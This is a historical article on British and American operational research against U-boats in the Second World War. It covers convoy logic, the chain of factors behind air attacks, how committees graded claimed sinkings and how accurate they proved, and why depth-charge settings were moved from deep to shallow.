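# Anti-submarine operational research in the Battle of the Atlantic

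## The U-boat war and the scientists who studied it

In the Battle of the Atlantic, from September 1939 to May 1945, German submarines (U-boats) attacked the shipping that supplied Britain, and British, Canadian and American ships and aircraft defended it. From 1941, civilian scientists worked inside the defenders' headquarters. They studied how crews were using their existing ships, aircraft and weapons, worked out why the results fell short, and advised commanders on what to change, while others did most of the work of inventing weapons.

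This work was called operational research, or operations research in America. Timothy Walton, an independent scholar who has studied its use against the U-boats, defines it, following a textbook by Philip Morse and George Kimball, as a scientific method of giving those in charge of an operation a quantitative basis for their decisions about it. The name dates from 1938. A. P. Rowe, who ran a radar research station, seems to have coined it for a small team's work on passing radar reports quickly to the people directing fighters, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

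### Why Britain sailed its ships in convoy

Britain could not go on fighting without imported food and fuel, and in 1917 U-boats came close to cutting off both. In April of that year they sank 444 ships totaling about 900,000 gross tons (a measure of a ship's enclosed space), when England had eight weeks' supply of fuel oil. These figures come from *Ocean Areas*, the opening chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), the US Navy analysts' own history of the campaign. The Admiralty, Britain's naval ministry, had twice rejected convoys because it lacked escorts. It then began grouping merchant ships under warship escort, and by October 1,501 ships had reached port in 99 convoys, with ten ships lost.

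Ships are safer in convoy because there are far fewer convoys than ships, and in so large an ocean a convoy is hardly easier to find than a single ship, as *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) explains. If 600 ships cross alone, a U-boat has 600 chances of meeting one, compared with twelve if they cross in convoys of 50. A U-boat that finds a convoy finds dozens of targets at once, but it cannot sink them all by itself. The drawback was that a great deal depended on each crossing. Three convoys that left New York in early March 1943 carried nearly a million tons of food, fuel and war supplies between them, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

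### What a U-boat could do, and where

A U-boat of this period was closer to a torpedo boat that could hide under water than to a modern submarine. On the surface it ran on diesel engines, which need air. Submerged, it ran on batteries, and it had to come up and run the diesels to recharge them. According to Walton, the standard 500-ton boat could travel 14,000 miles at 6 knots on the surface, or 2,800 miles at 17 knots, but only 65 miles at 4 knots, 28 at 6, or 14 at 8 on one charge of its batteries.

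Atlantic convoys usually made 7 or 9 knots. A submerged U-boat making 8 knots could keep up with a slow convoy for an hour and three quarters before its batteries were flat, but it could not keep up with a fast one. On the surface, it could make 17 knots and overtake either. To follow a convoy, or to get ahead of one and lie in wait, it had to travel on the surface, where aircraft could see it. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who led much of the British research, called the need to surface the "fundamental scientific background to the whole campaign", as quoted in Lancaster University's account of his work.

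The German method of attack also depended on surfacing. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, placed a line of them across a convoy's likely path. The first boat to sight the convoy followed at a distance and reported by radio, and the others closed in to form what became known as a wolf pack. A large pack usually took 20 hours or more to gather. Its boats then attacked independently, on the surface at night. The method had two weaknesses. The radio traffic let Allied direction-finders locate the boats that were transmitting, and any aircraft that forced the boat following the convoy to dive could make the pack lose contact, even if the aircraft sank nothing.

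### Two ways of attacking one

Escort ships hunted submerged U-boats with sonar, which the British called Asdic. It sent a pulse of sound through the water, and the returning echo gave the boat's distance and bearing. The ship then attacked with depth charges, explosives that go off at a preset depth. Asdic was of little use against surfaced boats, so Dönitz's crews preferred to attack on the surface after dark.

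Coastal Command, the RAF branch that flew over the sea, searched for surfaced U-boats by eye and with ASV, an airborne radar for detecting vessels. A crew that sighted a U-boat had a few minutes at most before it dived out of reach. The aircraft flew low over the boat and dropped a "stick" of several depth charges in a line, usually 250 pounds each. Experiments suggested that such a charge would sink a submarine only if it exploded within 15 to 20 feet of the hull, a distance known as the lethal radius. According to the Air Ministry, each chance to attack took several hundred hours of flying, with still more hours of work on the ground.

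For the first two years, this effort sank almost no U-boats. Dönitz joked that an aircraft could no more kill a submarine than a crow could kill a mole, and Colin Baxter, a historian of the airborne depth charge, credits Coastal Command with sinking only one U-boat before 1942.

Sinking U-boats was only a means of keeping the ocean open. *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, another chapter of the American history, includes a rough way to convert U-boats sunk into ships saved. Suppose a U-boat makes ten patrols in its life and sinks two ships on each. On average it is about halfway through that life when it is sunk, so sinking it saves about ten ships. Counting ships saved also gives credit to measures that sink no U-boats, such as routing a convoy around a waiting pack.

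### The course of the campaign

Germany began the war with about 30 ocean-going U-boats. The fall of France in June 1940 gave them bases on the Bay of Biscay, much nearer the convoy routes. In 1941, as their numbers grew and they came to attack usually in wolf packs, they sank about two million tons of shipping. When the United States entered the war, they moved to its barely defended coast, then returned in the autumn of 1942 to the middle of the Atlantic, beyond the reach of most land-based aircraft. In November they sank 116 ships, their highest monthly tonnage of the war. In March 1943 they sank 107 ships, with two thirds of the tonnage in convoy. That month about 40 boats attacked two neighbouring convoys and sank 20 ships, according to *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*. But in May the Allies sank 42 U-boats, according to Lloyd and colleagues, and Dönitz withdrew the rest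 from the North Atlantic. He tried again that autumn, but in October he lost 22 boats, which sank only three merchant ships and one escort. From 1944 the snorkel, a breathing tube for the diesels, hid many boats from aircraft, but they never again threatened to cut the supply line. By the end of the war, submarines of all the Axis navies had sunk 2,753 ships, according to *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II*, and the Allies had sunk an estimated 733 German boats.

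It is disputed how close Britain came to losing in March 1943. Stephen Roskill, the navy's official historian, wrote that the Admiralty considered abandoning convoys altogether. Lloyd and colleagues found no document from that month to support him, and the minutes of the Cabinet's committee on the U-boat war do not mention the idea. March was a very bad month, but the loss rate looks less desperate than the tonnage sunk. About 5% of the ships in the North Atlantic trade convoys were lost that month, compared with an average of 3% from autumn 1942 to spring 1943.

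The sudden recovery in May is hard to credit to anyone in particular. More escorts, long-range aircraft, escort carriers and better radar all arrived within a few months of one another, and each side was at times reading some of the other's coded signals. In *Black May*, Samuel Cox (2018) declines to call any one factor decisive. The scientists' advice also contributed, but with so many other influences its share is difficult to measure.

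### Who the scientists were

Blackett worked on anti-aircraft guns before he turned to U-boats. In 1940 he assembled a team of physiologists, physicists, mathematicians and surveyors, known as "Blackett's Circus", to study the guns' fire at unseen bombers. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command, and in June he formed the command's Operational Research Section (ORS).

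The section averaged about sixteen people and never had many more than twenty-five. One recruit, quoted by HistoryNet, counted three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers and eight physiologists and biologists, one of them an authority on oyster reproduction. Blackett cared more about whether people would question rules that everyone else took for granted than about what they had specialised in. Two members won Nobel Prizes, and six were, or later became, Fellows of the Royal Society. The physicist E. J. Williams took over when Blackett left, followed by Harold Larnder and C. H. Waddington.

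Working at headquarters gave the scientists access to operational records that weapons designers lacked. The signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records of each operation came into the headquarters and were generally too secret to pass on to the technical establishments, so anyone who wanted to analyse them had to sit in or near the operations room. The scientists could make recommendations but not give orders. In 1943 Larnder told his staff that they had the privilege of the old court jester, who could say things to his king that would have been outrageous from anyone else, and that they should use it sometimes but never abuse it.

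The Admiralty soon wanted a group of its own. Blackett put the case to its senior staff on 16 September 1941, in a talk whose notes survive as *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941), a paper that other services later copied. Histories differ over when he moved to the Admiralty. According to the Air Ministry, he became the navy's director of operational research in January 1942, while Lloyd and colleagues date the new directorate to December 1941. The Royal Society's catalogue entry for the notes largely settles the matter by dating his appointment as chief adviser from 10 December 1941. The Air Ministry adds that the department formed shortly after he moved. His paper also reached the US Navy, which acquired its own Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group (ASWORG) in spring 1942, while the German navy had nothing comparable.

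### A chain of four factors

In April 1941, on a visit to the navy's command centre in Liverpool, Blackett looked at a wall chart of known U-boat positions and worked out on the back of an envelope how many boats Coastal Command's crews ought to be sighting. He could then compare that number with how many they did sight. The habit of mind behind this runs through the whole subject. A total such as "U-boats sunk by aircraft" gives a commander little to act on, so the analyst breaks it into steps and asks at which step most of the effort is disappearing. For air attack the steps multiply:

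U-boats sunk = flying hours × sightings per hour × attacks per sighting × kills per attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force flies 40,000 hours and its crews sight one U-boat every 400 hours, for a total of 100 sightings. If half of the U-boats dive before the aircraft arrive, the crews make 50 attacks, and if 2% of those attacks succeed, they sink one U-boat. If 20% of attacks succeeded instead, the crews would sink ten in the same flying hours. To sink ten at the 2% rate, the air force would have to fly 400,000 hours, with ten times the aircraft, crews, mechanics and fuel.

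The chain also shows where there is room to improve. In this example, crews already attack half of the boats they sight, so perfect surprise could only double the number of attacks, while kills per attack could in principle rise fifty-fold. Kills per attack did rise during the war. The Air Ministry puts the killing rate of attacks on visible U-boats at 2 or 3% in 1941 and about 40% in 1944. The American figures in *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II* are lower because they cover air attacks in general. They rise from 1% in the first months of the war to 3% for most of 1942 and 25% from July 1943 to May 1944. The rate for surface escorts rose from 5% in 1942 to 30% in the last year of the war.

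Multiplying the factors assumes that each stays constant when another changes, but often it does not, because the enemy reacts. Once aircraft become deadly, U-boat commanders dive earlier or surface only at night, and sightings and attacks fall. The formula also leaves out any U-boat that dives undetected to avoid a patrol, loses its convoy and sinks nothing. In the wartime report *The A-B-C's of Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Hayes used a similar but shorter calculation to judge the entire campaign. He compared the percentage of U-boats that the Allies attacked, and the percentage of attacks that destroyed a U-boat, with the percentage of U-boats they had to destroy to win. He concluded that the Allies were losing by a large margin.

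The scientists needed several kinds of evidence to measure these factors and find out what would change them. They started with records of operations, which covered the real war but did not come from controlled experiments. A new tactic might arrive in the same month as a better explosive, making their effects hard to separate. The numbers were also small. Blackett gave an example in which technical staff calculate that weapon A is 50% more efficient than weapon B, but operations show two successes for A and four for B. If crews used the two equally often and the calculation was right, chance alone would still give B at least four of the six successes about 18% of the time, so the records do not show that B is better.

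According to the Naval Submarine League, the Americans tended to begin with a theory and then turn to the data for the numerical details, while the British began with the data and got to a theory later, if at all. Both could test a proposal in trials with real crews and machines but no enemy, and naval officers in Liverpool fought convoy battles as war games. Later researchers can also reconstruct events from both sides' records. Lloyd and colleagues, for instance, calibrated a computer simulation to two convoy battles of the winter of 1942–43 and used it to check wartime British studies of how the U-boats might have attacked more effectively. They concluded that the British analysts had been right, and that Dönitz could have sunk far more ships with the boats and torpedoes he already had.

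## How sunk U-boats were counted, and how often the claims were wrong

Kills per attack, the last factor in the chain, is the hardest to measure. A U-boat disappears from the surface whether it dives to escape or sinks, and a ship attacking by Asdic may never see its target. According to *Agreement Between Allied Assessments of Attacks on U-Boats*, an appendix to Sternhell and Thorndike's history, the Allies credited themselves with more sinkings than they had achieved in the First World War. They asked for better evidence in the Second World War.

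As soon as war broke out, the Admiralty set up a U-boat Assessment Committee, with members from the armed services and its own departments. The US Navy formed a similar committee after America entered the war. Each committee judged its own side's attacks, usually within a few weeks, and the Admiralty's also covered Commonwealth forces. The historian Axel Niestlé describes the procedure in *German U-Boat Losses During World War II* (1998, revised 2014). Crews submitted a special form with any other evidence they had, such as photographs, oil samples, wreckage or human remains.

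### From the crew's report to the grade

On 19 March 1944, a fighter and a torpedo bomber from the American escort carrier Block Island were patrolling the tropical Atlantic when the fighter pilot sighted U-1059 on the surface ten miles away. The US Navy's form for the incident, *Analysis of Anti-Submarine Action by Aircraft*, begins with the airmen's account. The fighter strafed the boat, and the bomber dropped two depth bombs, which exploded on either side of the conning tower. The boat rose in the water, settled back and sank stern first within 20 seconds. The bomber crashed as it circled for another run, killing the pilot and radioman.

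The physical evidence was unusually good. The pilots saw oil, debris and fifteen men in the water. The Americans rescued eight of them, including the captain, and salvaged a floating torpedo. The prisoners said that their boat had broken apart and sunk before they could put on life jackets, and that it had fired heavily at the aircraft, although the pilots had noticed no gunfire. According to the Navy's interrogation report, the captain and some of the crew had been taking a morning swim when the aircraft found them.

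The plotting room staff, who tracked the estimated position of each U-boat, gave their opinion next. They placed only one boat in the area, so only one sinking could be counted. They thought this attack had probably sunk it, but that it might have survived and been the target of three other attacks. The tactical analysis officer then graded this attack A, "known sunk", and divided the credit equally between the two aircraft. Another officer had graded the other three H, meaning there was too little evidence of a submarine.

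Without prisoners, the committees had less evidence. Photographs could show roughly where depth charges had exploded, and those of an attack on U-118 suggested that one set had exploded too far away to be lethal. If a U-boat was sunk later, its survivors could describe earlier attacks that had failed. Men from U-664 recalled four or five depth charges exploding above and behind them, and the naval intelligence officer John Riheldaffer compared their account with a list of recent attacks, including one for which the destroyer Borie had claimed a sinking.

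Crews and their commanders could claim a sinking on very little evidence. On 7 August 1943 Lieutenant Sallenger, a pilot from the carrier Card, found two U-boats side by side. He and other pilots attacked one until it went down, leaving a spreading patch of oil. The other dived, and Sallenger dropped a homing torpedo ahead of the swirl it left. He and his crew saw no result. When Card's captain forwarded squadron commander C. E. Jones's *ASW-6 Report* (1943), he still called the second boat "probably sunk", because Sallenger had dropped the torpedo correctly and the captain saw no reason to doubt that it had worked. The U-boat Archive identifies the boats as U-117, which sank, and U-66, which escaped and survived until May 1944.

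### The ten grades

The British and American committees used the same letters for their grades. Each grade covered a whole incident, which could include several attacks on one submarine in a more or less continuous fight. The table combines Niestlé's definitions with the grouping in *Attacks by Surface Craft*, another chapter of the American history.

| Grade | Meaning | Analysts' group |
|---|---|---|
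| A | Known sunk, with proof such as prisoners, wreckage or human remains | Sunk |
| B | Probably sunk: the committee felt sure but lacked concrete proof | Sunk |
| C | Probably damaged, possibly sunk | Damaged |
| D | Probably damaged badly enough to have to go home | Damaged |
| E | Probably slightly damaged, enough to hamper the patrol | Damaged |
| F | Insufficient evidence of damage | Undamaged |
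| G | No damage | Undamaged |
| H | Presence of a submarine uncertain | Non-submarine |
| I | Target not a submarine | Non-submarine |
| J | Insufficient evidence to assess | Non-submarine |

Sternhell and Thorndike counted every incident graded A or B as a sinking. To calculate how often attacks succeeded, analysts usually dropped the incidents graded H, I or J and divided the sinkings by the number that remained. This removed attacks on whales and wrecks, but it also removed some failed attacks on U-boats, because a submarine was probably present in a considerable number of the H cases. The committee was more likely to grade an attack H if it missed a submerged U-boat than if it sank one, because a miss was less likely to leave evidence that a boat was there. Dropping the H cases therefore overstates the success rate.

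The size of this error depends on the kind of attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aircraft and ships each attack 100 real U-boats and sink 20. Aircrews can see the boats they attack, so nobody doubts that a U-boat was there, and the analysts correctly calculate a kill rate of 20%. The ships attack by Asdic, and 30 of their 80 failures leave so little trace that the committee grades them H. The analysts drop those 30, divide 20 by 70 and get 29%. The ships' kill rate now appears over 40% higher than the aircraft's, although the two did equally well.

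False targets could also bias the figures the other way. If a committee wrongly accepted that a submarine had been present, it graded the attack F or G, which lowered the apparent kill rate. Such mistakes were easy to make. In 1,518 American practice attacks with ahead-thrown weapons, crews aimed 370, or 24%, at something other than the submarine, even though they knew a real one was close by. The problem grew worse after U-boats began using the snorkel, when airmen searching for a small pipe in the waves mistook whirlwinds and spouting whales for one. Niestlé writes that the Allies discovered the extent of these false sightings only several years after the war.

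### The total was nearly right

When Germany surrendered, the Allies obtained a list of its lost U-boats, with the date and position of each loss. The appendix to the American history compares this list with the committees' grades:

| Period | A | B | A and B together | German list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 – June 1940 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| July 1940 – March 1941 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 13 |
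| April – December 1941 | 26 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| January – September 1942 | 27 | 23 | 50 | 50 |
| October 1942 – June 1943 | 79 | 49 | 128 | 144 |
| July 1943 – May 1944 | 117 | 79 | 196 | 206 |
| June 1944 – May 1945 | 105 | 54 | 159 | 179 |
| Whole war | 391 | 213 | 604 | 643 |

These figures date from the end of the war in Europe, when neither side's records of the last months were complete, so the totals are lower than later ones. The committees credited their forces with 94% of the losses on the German list. They gave too many credits in only one period, when seven B grades matched no known sinking. Part of the overall shortfall came from mines and accidents that no Allied crew saw.

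The appendix starts from the committees' grades and gives no total for crews' claims, but the grades show that the committees seldom credited a sinking. A wartime table in the Royal Australian Navy's files (1944) covers 276 attacks and hunts between January and March 1943. The assessors judged that 27 had sunk or probably sunk a U-boat, 49 had damaged one, and 200 had left the U-boat unharmed.

The committees' count was also close for Italian submarines, with 79 sinkings allowed against 80 on the Italian list, but less so for Japanese ones, with 100 allowed against 123. The evidence was strongest for the Italian sinkings, 91% of which were graded A, compared with 65% of the German and 38% of the Japanese. Italian crews tended to surface and surrender, whereas Japanese crews seldom did, and ships in the Pacific had less time to stay and look for wreckage. Intelligence from Europe was also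 better, and had supplied the names of 67 of the lost Italian boats before Italy's armistice. The close agreement on Italian losses was therefore partly due to intelligence, and not only to the committees' judgment of explosions and oil slicks.

### Who sank which boat

The total number of sinkings can be correct even when many individual credits are wrong. If a committee grades an unsuccessful attack B and a successful one C, the two mistakes cancel in the total. Sternhell and Thorndike acknowledge in their appendix that attempts to match B grades to particular lost boats often failed, and they call any single B grade "questionable" as evidence of a sinking.

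German records could not settle all of these cases. The German list is a good count of losses, because a boat that never came home was certainly lost, but U-boat Command often did not know what had happened to it. When a boat fell silent, staff ordered it at least three times over several days to report. They often kept it on their charts for weeks in case its radio had broken. According to Niestlé, U-boat Command never learned the exact date or cause of more than 60% of losses on operations.

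After the surrender, Allied officers tried to account for missing U-boats. In *Recommendation for Reassessment of Attacks*, a US Navy memorandum of 21 September 1945, they made the case for the sinking of U-869 largely by elimination. German records showed that it should have reached the Gibraltar area in February 1945 and had not reported since. The officers reviewed the attacks there and picked the two most promising, by the American ship Fowler and the French ship L'Indiscret. One crew had seen lumps of oily sludge, and the other had seen a black object break the surface and sink. The officers recommended raising both attacks from G to B. In 1991 divers found a U-boat wreck off New Jersey, which they later identified as U-869.

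In the same memorandum, the officers recommended lowering other grades. A Coast Guard cutter off Florida had held contact for 13 hours with a motionless target on the seabed, and the committee had graded its attack B. German records showed no U-boat in the area, so the officers recommended changing the grade to I.

Historians have been revising the credits ever since. According to Derek Law's bibliography, Niestlé claims to have changed 20% of the accepted causes of loss. If that applies to all 757 losses that the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies says his book covers, he changed about 150. According to History of War's review of the 2014 edition, most of his changes concern unexplained losses that officials matched to known attacks after the war, and wartime credits have proved more accurate. The 20% is therefore a poor estimate of the error in the grades the scientists used.

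R. M. Coppock of the British Ministry of Defence's Naval Historical Branch also revised many cases. *Axis Submarines Destroyed by Canadian Forces, 1939-1945* (Fisher 2002) incorporates Coppock's and Niestlé's work in a list of 51 submarines. For six of them, earlier lists had credited a different ship or squadron, or had given no known cause. Canadian forces also lost credit for three other boats. Some of these changes affect the comparison between ships and aircraft. For example, official lists credited U-756 first to British aircraft, then to an American squadron, and later to the Canadian corvette Morden.

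Wrecks provide a test independent of paper records. Between 1997 and 2013 the archaeologist Innes McCartney dived on U-boats sunk in the English Channel in the last year of the war and compared them with the Admiralty's final list of 1946. McCartney (2020) reports in *The Archaeology of Second World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel* that the Admiralty had the right boat in the right place in 20 of 35 cases (57%). For losses up to September 1944 it was right 81% of the time. After that, U-boats nearly stopped using their radios, the Admiralty lost track of them, and its accuracy fell to 36%. Most of the mistakes involved B grades. McCartney found no sign that anyone had manipulated the results, and thought the grades were as correct as the evidence allowed.

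Ten of the wrecks McCartney studied do not match any sinking on the Admiralty's list for the Channel. The Admiralty had recorded most of those boats as probably sunk elsewhere, so finding them barely changes the total for the war, but it does change how effective each weapon appears. In 1946 the Admiralty credited mines with one of the Channel sinkings. McCartney credits them with six, or 18% of the boats lost there. When a mine sank a U-boat, there was no attacking crew to report it. His revisions also reduce the number of sinkings credited to aircraft and to Hedgehog, a weapon that threw small contact-fused bombs ahead of a ship, and increase the number credited to depth charges. He suspects that officers found Hedgehog hits easier to verify and had more faith in the weapon.

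Suppose this time that, in the example of the invented ships and aircraft, the committee recognises all 200 attacks as attacks on real submarines but credits aircraft with five of the 20 U-boats that ships sank. The total of 40 is still correct, but the kill rate is now 25% for aircraft and 15% for ships. A commander might move money and crews to aircraft even though the true rates are equal.

The real numbers were often small enough for a few wrongly credited sinkings to change a comparison. In the table for early 1943, ships acting alone had sunk 12 U-boats in 124 hunts, or 9.7%, and shore-based aircraft acting alone had sunk 10 in 146 attacks, or 6.9%. If aircraft had actually sunk two of the U-boats credited to ships, both rates would be about 8%. Comparing the same weapon before and after a change in tactics is safer, as long as the committee judges claims in the same way throughout,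 because much the same error then affects both figures.

### What U-boat captains claimed

U-boat captains overclaimed too. They radioed their successes to Dönitz's headquarters, often in suspiciously round numbers. The command's war diary records that after one convoy battle, U-432 reported sinking five steamers totaling 25,000 tons and U-85 three totaling 15,000, both averaging exactly 5,000 tons a ship. In August 1940 the British government's news service compared the dates of sinkings claimed by prisoners from U-13 with those of actual losses. According to *Fanciful Claims*, a newspaper article held by the National Library of New Zealand, the service concluded that captains claimed a hit every time they fired a torpedo, and sometimes when they hadn't fired one. That was propaganda, but German records from September 1943 include a much better documented case.

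That month Dönitz sent a pack back to the North Atlantic with the Zaunkönig, a torpedo that homed in on the sound of a ship's propellers, and the pack attacked convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. In its war diary for 24 September, the day after the battle ended, the command credited the pack with sinking twelve escorts for certain and three more probably, along with nine merchant ships totalling 46,500 tons. The pack had actually sunk three escorts and six merchant ships and damaged a fourth escort beyond repair, as Fisher (1993) recounts in *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*.

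The captains' mistakes were understandable. The Zaunkönig torpedo became live only 400 metres from the boat and might then home in on it, so the captain usually had to dive as soon as he had fired. He could hear an explosion but not see what had caused it, and the command expected some of the torpedoes to go off by themselves.

The command used these reports to evaluate its new weapon. It counted 13 certain hits in 24 firings and put the success rate at 54%. In Fisher's account, torpedoes hit only four escorts, one for every six firings. In its diary, the command called the torpedo's use "entirely successful" and set out plans to equip all operational boats with it. It also blamed fog for preventing a greater victory, and credited part of the success to boats that stayed on the surface and fought off aircraft with their guns. One of them, U-338, reported in its last message that it was doing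 this.

Dönitz concluded that his boats could attack convoys successfully again. But within five days of the battle the Canadian navy had developed a noisemaker that ships could tow to draw the torpedoes away, and by November his offensive had collapsed.

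## What attack reports showed about depth-charge settings

Coastal Command knew that its depth charges were performing poorly. In 1941 E. J. Williams of its Operational Research Section reviewed air attacks on U-boats up to August of that year. About 1% had definitely sunk the boat, another 2.5% had probably sunk it, and a further 15% had caused some damage. In his report, which the Air Ministry's historians count among the classics of operational research, Williams blamed much of the failure on crews wrongly preparing to attack U-boats that had already gone deep.

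### Why crews set their charges deep

A depth charge has a pistol, a firing device that water pressure sets off at a chosen depth. For the first two years of the war, Coastal Command's crews usually set it for 100 to 150 feet, or used a fuze with a one-second delay.

There was a sensible argument for the deep setting. Lookouts on a U-boat would often see an aircraft perhaps two minutes before it arrived, and the boat would dive. Clearing the deck and getting the hull under took some of that time. When the aircraft arrived, the boat had been out of sight for an average of 50 seconds, according to the naval analyst Brian McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*. A boat going down at about 2 feet a second would be 100 feet deep by then, so anyone who wanted to hit the average U-boat would set the charges for 100 feet or a little more.

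This gets the depth of the average boat roughly right, but the crew also needs to know where the boat is horizontally. Once the hull is out of sight, the captain can turn either way and change speed. *Attacks by Aircraft*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's history, gives American analysts' later calculations of how the patch of sea that might contain the boat grows. They used the turning circle of the standard 500-ton boat and allowed it any speed from 3 to 7 knots. The patch stays very small for the first 15 seconds or so, but after a minute it covers about 270,000 square feet, or six acres. A stick of four charges can cover at most about 30,000 square feet, a ninth of the patch, and only if it explodes at the right depth.

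The analysts used the term "blind time" for the interval between the attacker's last useful information on the boat's position and the explosion. It was about five seconds for charges dropped on a visible boat, which could move half its own length in that time, and nearly a minute for the average boat in the original argument.

### The boats that were slow to dive

Williams counted how many U-boats had gone deep by the time the aircraft attacked. In about 40% of attacks, the boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Analysts came to call these Class A attacks. Williams estimated that a boat in this state was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under longer.

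Nearly all the charges missed, whether the U-boat was deep or shallow. Nobody knew where the deep boats were. Crews could see the shallow ones, or had only just lost sight of them, but the charges exploded more than 80 feet below the hull, far outside the charges' lethal radius.

According to McCue, Williams advised crews to set their charges shallow and drop them closer together instead of trying to hit the average U-boat. This meant giving up on the boats that had dived promptly, which were more than half of the targets, to have a real chance against the rest.

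A paper of December 1939 had already pointed out that many U-boats were on or near the surface when attacked, and that attacks on the others would achieve little. Coastal Command's air staff agreed that surfaced boats were the targets that mattered, but the depth settings did not change. Williams's count, drawn from nearly two years of attacks, was much harder to ignore.

Another option was to keep the deep setting and make the explosion bigger. According to Lancaster University, the ORS found that the force of an explosion fell off with roughly the square of the distance, so the amount of explosive needed grew faster than the lethal radius. If that is right, a 250-pound charge with a lethal radius of 19 feet would have needed about twenty times as much explosive, or 5,000 pounds, to sink a surfaced boat from 100 feet down.

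### Working out the chance of a kill

American analysts worked through an example that shows how depth, aim and explosive combine. An aircraft attacks a Class A U-boat with four 350-pound depth bombs. Each bomb contains 250 pounds of TNT, has a lethal radius of 17½ feet and explodes 30 feet down. The centre of the U-boat's hull may be anywhere from 6½ feet deep, if the boat is on the surface, to 40 feet deep, if it has been under for 15 seconds. They treated every depth in that range as equally likely.

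A bomb sinks the boat if it explodes within 17½ feet of the hull, or about 25 feet of the hull's centre line. A bomb that explodes 30 feet down can be up to 25 feet to one side of a boat at the same depth and still sink it. If the boat is on the surface, the vertical distance takes up most of the 25 feet, so the bomb has to explode almost underneath. Averaged over all the depths, the bomb must be within about 20 feet on either side. Lengthwise, it can be up to 95 feet ahead or astern of the middle of the boat. Each bomb therefore has a lethal area 190 feet long and 40 feet wide.

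If the aircraft crosses the U-boat at right angles and drops a stick of four bombs 40 feet apart, the four lethal areas just touch and form a rectangle 160 feet along the aircraft's track and 190 feet across it. The boat sinks if its centre is inside this rectangle, so the middle of the stick must fall within 80 feet of the boat's centre along the track (the error "in range") and within 95 feet to the side (the error "in line").

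The analysts assumed a probable error of 120 feet in range and 65 feet in line, meaning that half of all attacks would come closer than that. For normally distributed errors, a probable error is 0.6745 of a standard deviation, so the standard deviations are 178 and 96 feet. The 80-foot limit is 0.45 standard deviations, and 35% of attacks fall inside it. The 95-foot limit is 0.99 standard deviations, and 68% fall inside that. If the two errors are independent:

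chance of a kill = 0.35 × 0.68 = 0.24

This assumes that the errors scatter evenly around the boat and that each bomb falls exactly where it should in the stick.

By the same geometry, a bomb can sink a boat only if it explodes within about 25 feet of the hull's centre line. A bomb exploding at 30 feet can therefore sink a boat anywhere in the Class A range, while one exploding at 50 feet can sink only boats whose centres are at least 25 feet deep. At 100 feet it cannot sink any Class A boat, and the chance falls from 24% to zero however well the pilot aims. Real explosions have no exact lethal limit, and a near miss can still damage a boat, but the deep setting clearly lost most of the chances that Williams had counted.

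### A year to change the setting

The change from 100 feet to 25, which the popular history site Weapons and Warfare describes as all that was required, took about a year. According to Lancaster University's account, Coastal Command adopted a setting of 50 feet by the end of 1941 and 25 feet in the summer of 1942. The scientists thought 50 feet was still too deep, especially because fuze errors made the actual depth about 65 feet. On the American geometry, a charge exploding at 65 feet would miss practically every Class A boat, so the 50-foot setting should have gained very little.

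According to the Air Ministry, however, no pistol in 1941 could fire a charge at less than 100 feet, and one that worked at 25 feet appeared only in July 1942. The two accounts conflict over whether British crews could have used a 50-foot setting at all, but both date the setting that Williams wanted to the summer of 1942. If the Air Ministry is right, the most famous example of getting more out of an old weapon depended on a new part. Walton also describes a long process in which the ORS had to persuade the air staff with evidence.

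The change then went into standing orders. *Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41*, transcribed by the forum member k9kiwi, gives a set from after U-boats had begun to fight back on the surface. Crews were to use the 25-foot setting and release their charges from a height of 50 feet. If a boat had been submerged for more than 30 seconds, they were normally to save their charges for a better chance, unless the boat was threatening a convoy or the aircraft was near the end of its patrol.

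### What happened when the Americans changed

The American records allow a better test because crews used both settings for some months. When the United States entered the war, settings of 50 feet were common. In the first half of 1942, American aircraft made 174 attacks without help from ships, and 4.6% of them sank or seriously damaged a U-boat (grades A to D). By the second half of the year the usual setting was 25 feet, and 11% of 167 such attacks sank or seriously damaged a U-boat.

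In 39 of those 167 attacks, the crews had still used 50 feet. Only one of the 39 (3%) sank or damaged a boat, compared with about 14% of the other attacks. If the setting had made no difference, a gap that large in favour of the shallower setting would have occurred by chance about 4% of the time. This comparison is fairer than one between the two halves of the year because both groups of attacks took place in the same months. But crews who were slow to change their settings may have been behind in other ways too.

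The American fuze provided a further test, by accident. In trials in the first seven months of 1943, bombs set for 25 feet exploded anywhere from 27 to 64 feet down, and at about 40 on average. British charges fired at very nearly the depth on the dial. The American analysts compared each country's results with what their theory predicted for sticks of different sizes:

| Charges in the stick (approximate) | British, predicted | British, actual | American, predicted | American, actual |
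|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.5% | 20% | 23.5% | 11% |
| 4 | 34% | 28% | 41.5% | 27% |
| 6 | 51% | 37% | 54% | 33% |
| 8 | 57% | 55% | 66% | 36% |

British crews achieved 73 to 98% of the predicted kills, and American crews 47 to 65%. The British figures cover only daylight attacks on visible boats, while the American ones include boats that had submerged. The analysts thought they had more than compensated for this by counting serious damage as a success for the Americans. They attributed the American shortfall to the fuze. That explanation is reasonable, but the crews also differed in training and experience, and the comparison cannot separate those effects from the effect of explosion depth.

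The reports for late 1942 also suggest that Williams's Class A was slightly too broad. American crews sank or damaged 41% of the fully surfaced boats they attacked and 32% of those with only the stern or conning tower showing. For boats that had been under for less than 15 seconds, which still count as Class A, the figure was 3% in 38 attacks, no better than for boats that had been under for 15 to 30 seconds. None of the 34 attacks on boats that had been under for more than 30 seconds did serious damage. The ORS found a similar sharp drop. In practice, success depended on whether the crew could still see the boat when they released their charges.

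### How far off the crews really were

At the end of 1942, with the shallow setting in use, results were still disappointing. To improve them, the air staff wanted a bigger bomb, while the ORS scientists wanted more small ones in each stick.

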